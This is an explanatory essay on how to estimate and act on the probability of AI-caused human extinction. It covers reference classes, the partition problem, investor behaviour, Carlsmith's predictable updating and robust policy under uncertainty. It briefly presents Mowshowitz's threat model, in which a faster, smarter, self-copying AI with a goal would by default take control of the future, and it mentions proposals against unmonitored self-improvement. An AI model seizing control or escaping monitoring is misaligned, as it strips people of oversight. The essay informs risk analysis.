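Cowen might mean that hardly anything kills humanity, so a person who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and for AI people can pick one that suits them. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since farming began, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. (Fossils don't show that each newcomer wiped out the previous species, but he only needs the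 example to show how easily someone can find a rival reference class.)

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1%. The aliens on the starship could be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they could be long dead. By this reasoning, listing more possibilities would lower the estimated risk from the starship, even though the actual danger would be the same.

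Or he might mean that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, because nobody had studied the question yet.

Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and that Cowen hadn't chosen one.

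The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also replied to Cowen, but relied more on a claim about AI. He thinks that if people build something faster and more intelligent than themselves that can copy itself and has a goal, it will by default take control of the future, and that people don't have to predict how it would do so to reach this conclusion. He also rejected the idea that people might as well go ahead because AI is coming anyway. If everyone must eventually board a plane that may not land safely, he would spend the time before take-off working on airline safety.

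Mowshowitz may be wrong that greater intelligence brings that much power, or that people couldn't keep control. But a critic has to dispute those claims directly, because pointing out that the future is hard to predict doesn't answer them.

### Two outcomes or ten

Alexander also wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example was whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. The rule applies the *principle of indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, a difficulty called the *partition problem*.

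| Possible outcomes on the list | Probability of each | Total probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, survival | 50% | 50% |
| Extinction, nine kinds of survival | 10% | 10% |
| Three kinds of extinction, survival | 25% | 75% |

The person who made these lists knows equally little in all three cases.

The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the world economy will next double in somewhere between 1 and 15 years. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it will take less than 8 years. But she could describe the same range as annual growth of between 4.7% and 100%. Doubling in 8 years requires growth of about 9.1%, so if all growth rates are equally likely, the chance of a doubling time below 8 years is

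$$\frac{100-9.1}{100-4.7}\approx 95\%$$

Mowshowitz ran into this problem too. He remarked that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing people value, so a true agnostic should expect a bad outcome. Counting arrangements of matter is another way of dividing up the possibilities, and it makes nearly all of them disasters.

Ignorance alone therefore supports neither Alexander's 50% nor Cowen's "distant possibility". Any probability for extinction has to be based on some view of how AI works, what people will do with it, or which past cases it resembles. Alexander mostly accepts this, since he says anyone who gives a number other than 50% has to make a specific case for it.

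### The case for ignoring the numbers

Cowen's position is easier to defend as advice about decisions. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, points out that people can imagine many technologies leading to catastrophe. For example, video games might absorb people so completely that they never have children, and universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to die out slowly. A government that blocked every invention for which someone could imagine such an outcome would have blocked schools and vaccines.

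A precise number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, but they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. An official who takes this view might disregard both a 1% estimate and a 10% estimate, and deal with AI's harms as they appear.

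That works for harms that people can repair afterwards, but it would not work for extinction. The official would have to forecast whether AI could cause irreparable harm. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that philosophers who dismiss the danger often don't make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. Cowen's essay is unclear in the same way.

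Doubts about forecasting also apply to people who want to press ahead with AI. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, then called AI Snake Oil, objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make the danger worse. Cowen's fifth step includes forecasts about AI's benefits and about China.

### Cowen's later forecasts

Cowen has since made several forecasts himself. According to Fortune (2026), he told a New York conference in May 2026 that AI would change most jobs but would not cause mass unemployment. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of one of his talks, which says that "human bottlenecks" will limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. In August he wrote in The Free Press that not much could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

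These forecasts may be right, and Cowen always allowed for imperfect short-term prediction. But growth of 2.5% is far below the 30% that Davidson considered plausible, so Cowen no longer seems to treat all scenarios as equally distant. His reason is that people and institutions will slow AI down, a claim others can check against evidence.

Cowen also thinks that how people who worry about AI invest shows what they really expect. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he challenged them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on *puts*, options that pay out if share prices fall far enough, and to keep the rest of their money invested. The journalist Tom Chivers had said that betting against the market made no sense for him, because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously and saw a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. Cowen answered that most disasters would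 alarm investors well before everyone died. He suggested that people don't buy puts because, deep down, they think AI won't be that bad.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied that worriers and enthusiasts make the same prediction about the stock market, because both expect AI to become enormously powerful. Worriers had advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay out if the market soars. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, others say they can't bet on an event they can't foresee. Cowen said something similar in 2023.

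Someone worried about AI could also refuse Cowen's bet because the puts cost too much. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster each year, and that in half of such disasters share prices would crash early enough for her to collect. Her puts then have a 0.5% chance of paying out each year because of AI, so they would have to pay 200 times their cost to break even on that risk alone. She could still reasonably be alarmed, because a 1% annual risk comes to about 18% over 20 years.

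The Japan Times (2025) published a broader argument that if sophisticated investors expected AI to transform the economy, asset prices should reflect that expectation. But those prices depend on investors' forecasts, and if nobody can foresee what AI will do, investors can't either.

### What doubt does to a forecast

When a forecaster learns that her methods are less reliable than she thought, she should usually widen her range. Suppose that in 2026 she expects transformative AI in 2040, 14 years away, and gives an 80% chance that it will take between 7 and 28 years. After reading about the poor record of long-range forecasts, she widens that 80% range to between 3.5 and 56 years. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, her probabilities change as follows.

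| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 2033 to 2054 | 2029 to 2082 |
| Chance that it arrives within 5 years | 3% | 17% |
| Chance that it takes more than 50 years | 1% | 12% |

Her central estimate is still 2040, but very early and very late arrival have both become much more likely. A person who says "nobody knows when it will happen, so there's no hurry" overlooks the greater chance of very early arrival.

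Doubt about a probability works differently. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an argument for disaster is mistaken, in which case the risk is 1%, and thinks the risk is 50% if the argument is right. Overall, the risk is

$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times50\%=5.9\%$$

although the most likely figure is 1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the world is more likely than not to be one where the risk is below 3%. For someone deciding whether to take the gamble once, the average is the relevant number. The gap between 1% and 50% shows how much she could learn by finding out whether the argument is right.

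### Believing it only on sight

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes accepting a forecast without feeling that it was true. When he first heard about the danger from AI in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough that he worked on the problem professionally, but he still had trouble picturing a disaster. He expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he used the new ones.

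A friend told Carlsmith that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 artificial characters in a simulated village, and the characters held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith saw a picture of it and felt more inclined to believe he was living in a simulation himself. But he had already been almost certain he would see something like this, so the picture should hardly have changed his view.

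Probability theory has a rule about this. Let $D$ be a disaster, and let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be all the different things a forecaster might observe next, exactly one of which will happen. The probability of $D$ is the sum of its probabilities together with each observation, so

$$P(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(e_i)\,P(D\mid e_i)$$

$P(D\mid e_i)$ is the probability she will give to disaster if she observes $e_i$ and reasons correctly. Her probability today must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

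Carlsmith's example used GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly intelligent, and would put the risk of disaster at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Today's figure should then be

$$0.8\times50\%+0.2\times10\%=42\%$$

Someone who says 10% today because the danger feels remote, but who would say 50% on meeting the model, is contradicting herself.

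The rule also limits how much alarm a person can expect to feel later. Let $r$ be the chance that someone now at 10% will later hold a probability of 50% or more. Her average future probability is lowest if she ends up at exactly 50% in those cases and at zero in all the others, so

$$0.10\ge0.5\,r,\qquad r\le0.2$$

She can allow at most a 20% chance of becoming that worried. If she thinks the chance is higher, she should raise her 10% now. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million, as the philosopher David Thorstad did, can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever putting it above 0.2%. The limit also applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster can allow at most a 1% chance of falling to 99% or lower.

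The rule allows people to predict which way they will probably change their mind, although it is sometimes misstated as forbidding this. Carlsmith imagines a passenger in a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She should expect to see no sign and become slightly more worried. There is an 80% chance that her estimate of the risk will rise to 10% and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero, which averages 8%. If her estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears, she either has other evidence or didn't really believe in the waterfall before.

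Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a report that gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if the systems arrive. He realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he were facing such a machine, and he soon raised the 5% to more than 10%.

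Carlsmith's reasoning works only if his future reaction is reliable. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand for that reason. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more. But people also get used to things quickly, and a machine that would once have astonished them can seem ordinary when they use it in familiar surroundings. Cowen worries that talking about disaster makes it seem too likely, while Carlsmith worries that it seems unreal from a distance. Both effects may exist, but neither man has measured them.

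People's probabilities can also be less consistent than the arithmetic requires. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in $10^{50}$ and then, a second later, one in $10^{40}$. She has violated the rule by a wide margin, but only because she had never thought about the question. He recommends admitting when an old estimate was careless and moving straight to a better one.

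Carlsmith's account supports a modest version of the claim that people have to live through a change to understand it. He had predicted better language models, but he grasped what his prediction meant only after using one. People can use the rule to correct for some of this in advance by asking what they would believe if they saw a particular result and how likely they are to see it.

### Planning with less foresight

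A government can prepare for AI without first agreeing on a probability. One method is *scenario planning*, in which planners describe several futures and ask how they would cope with each, without having to say which is most likely. The usual example is the oil company Shell, whose planners in the early 1970s described a future in which exporting countries forced up the price of oil. By most accounts, Shell then handled the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. The method helps only if one of the futures resembles what happens, and planners can't describe an outcome they have no concept of.

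A government can also look for a *robust policy*, one that works tolerably in every scenario. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Policy | AI spreads slowly | AI advances fast and safely | AI advances fast and dangerously |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| A long halt | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Audits and monitoring | 57 | 90 | 35 |

Audits and monitoring score within 15 points of the best policy in every column, though they are never the best. The other two policies can fall short by 50 and 70 points. If the two safe scenarios are equally likely, audits and monitoring have the highest expected score for any probability of danger between about 16% and 72%. People who disagree widely about the risk could therefore support the same policy.

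That conclusion depends on how well the audits work. If audits scored only 10 in the dangerous scenario, they would have the highest expected score only when the probability of danger was between about 39% and 49%. The government has avoided choosing an exact probability, but it still needs to forecast the effects of its own policy.

People with very different forecasts support some of the same proposals. In their joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the *AI 2027* authors support transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI. They would also prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself unmonitored.

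In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on broader goals. They argue that humanity needs a way of living alongside AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough international stability to make that possible. Few people would object to these goals, but choosing how to achieve them is hard.

The comment on AI Snake Oil quotes a stricter test: policies should help on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. Some measures, such as better protection against hackers, might pass. But the same test would rule out buying fire insurance, which wastes money unless the house burns down.

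A third method is to choose early indicators and decide beforehand how to respond to them. For example, a government might require outside audits once AI does a certain share of the research at the company that makes it. Agreeing on the threshold early makes it harder for people to explain away the result.

An indicator has to be able to reassure people as well as alarm them. Carlsmith once overheard a worrier say that he would accept evidence for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, which breaks the rule about averages. Suppose the risk is 10%, and there is a 30% chance of seeing a warning sign by 2028 that would raise it to 24%. If the sign doesn't appear, the risk has to fall to 4%, because

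$$0.3\times24\%+0.7\times4\%=10\%$$

Indicators also have to appear early enough for people to act on them. The passenger on the river has a mile to reach the bank, but a driver may see a crash coming only a split second before it happens.
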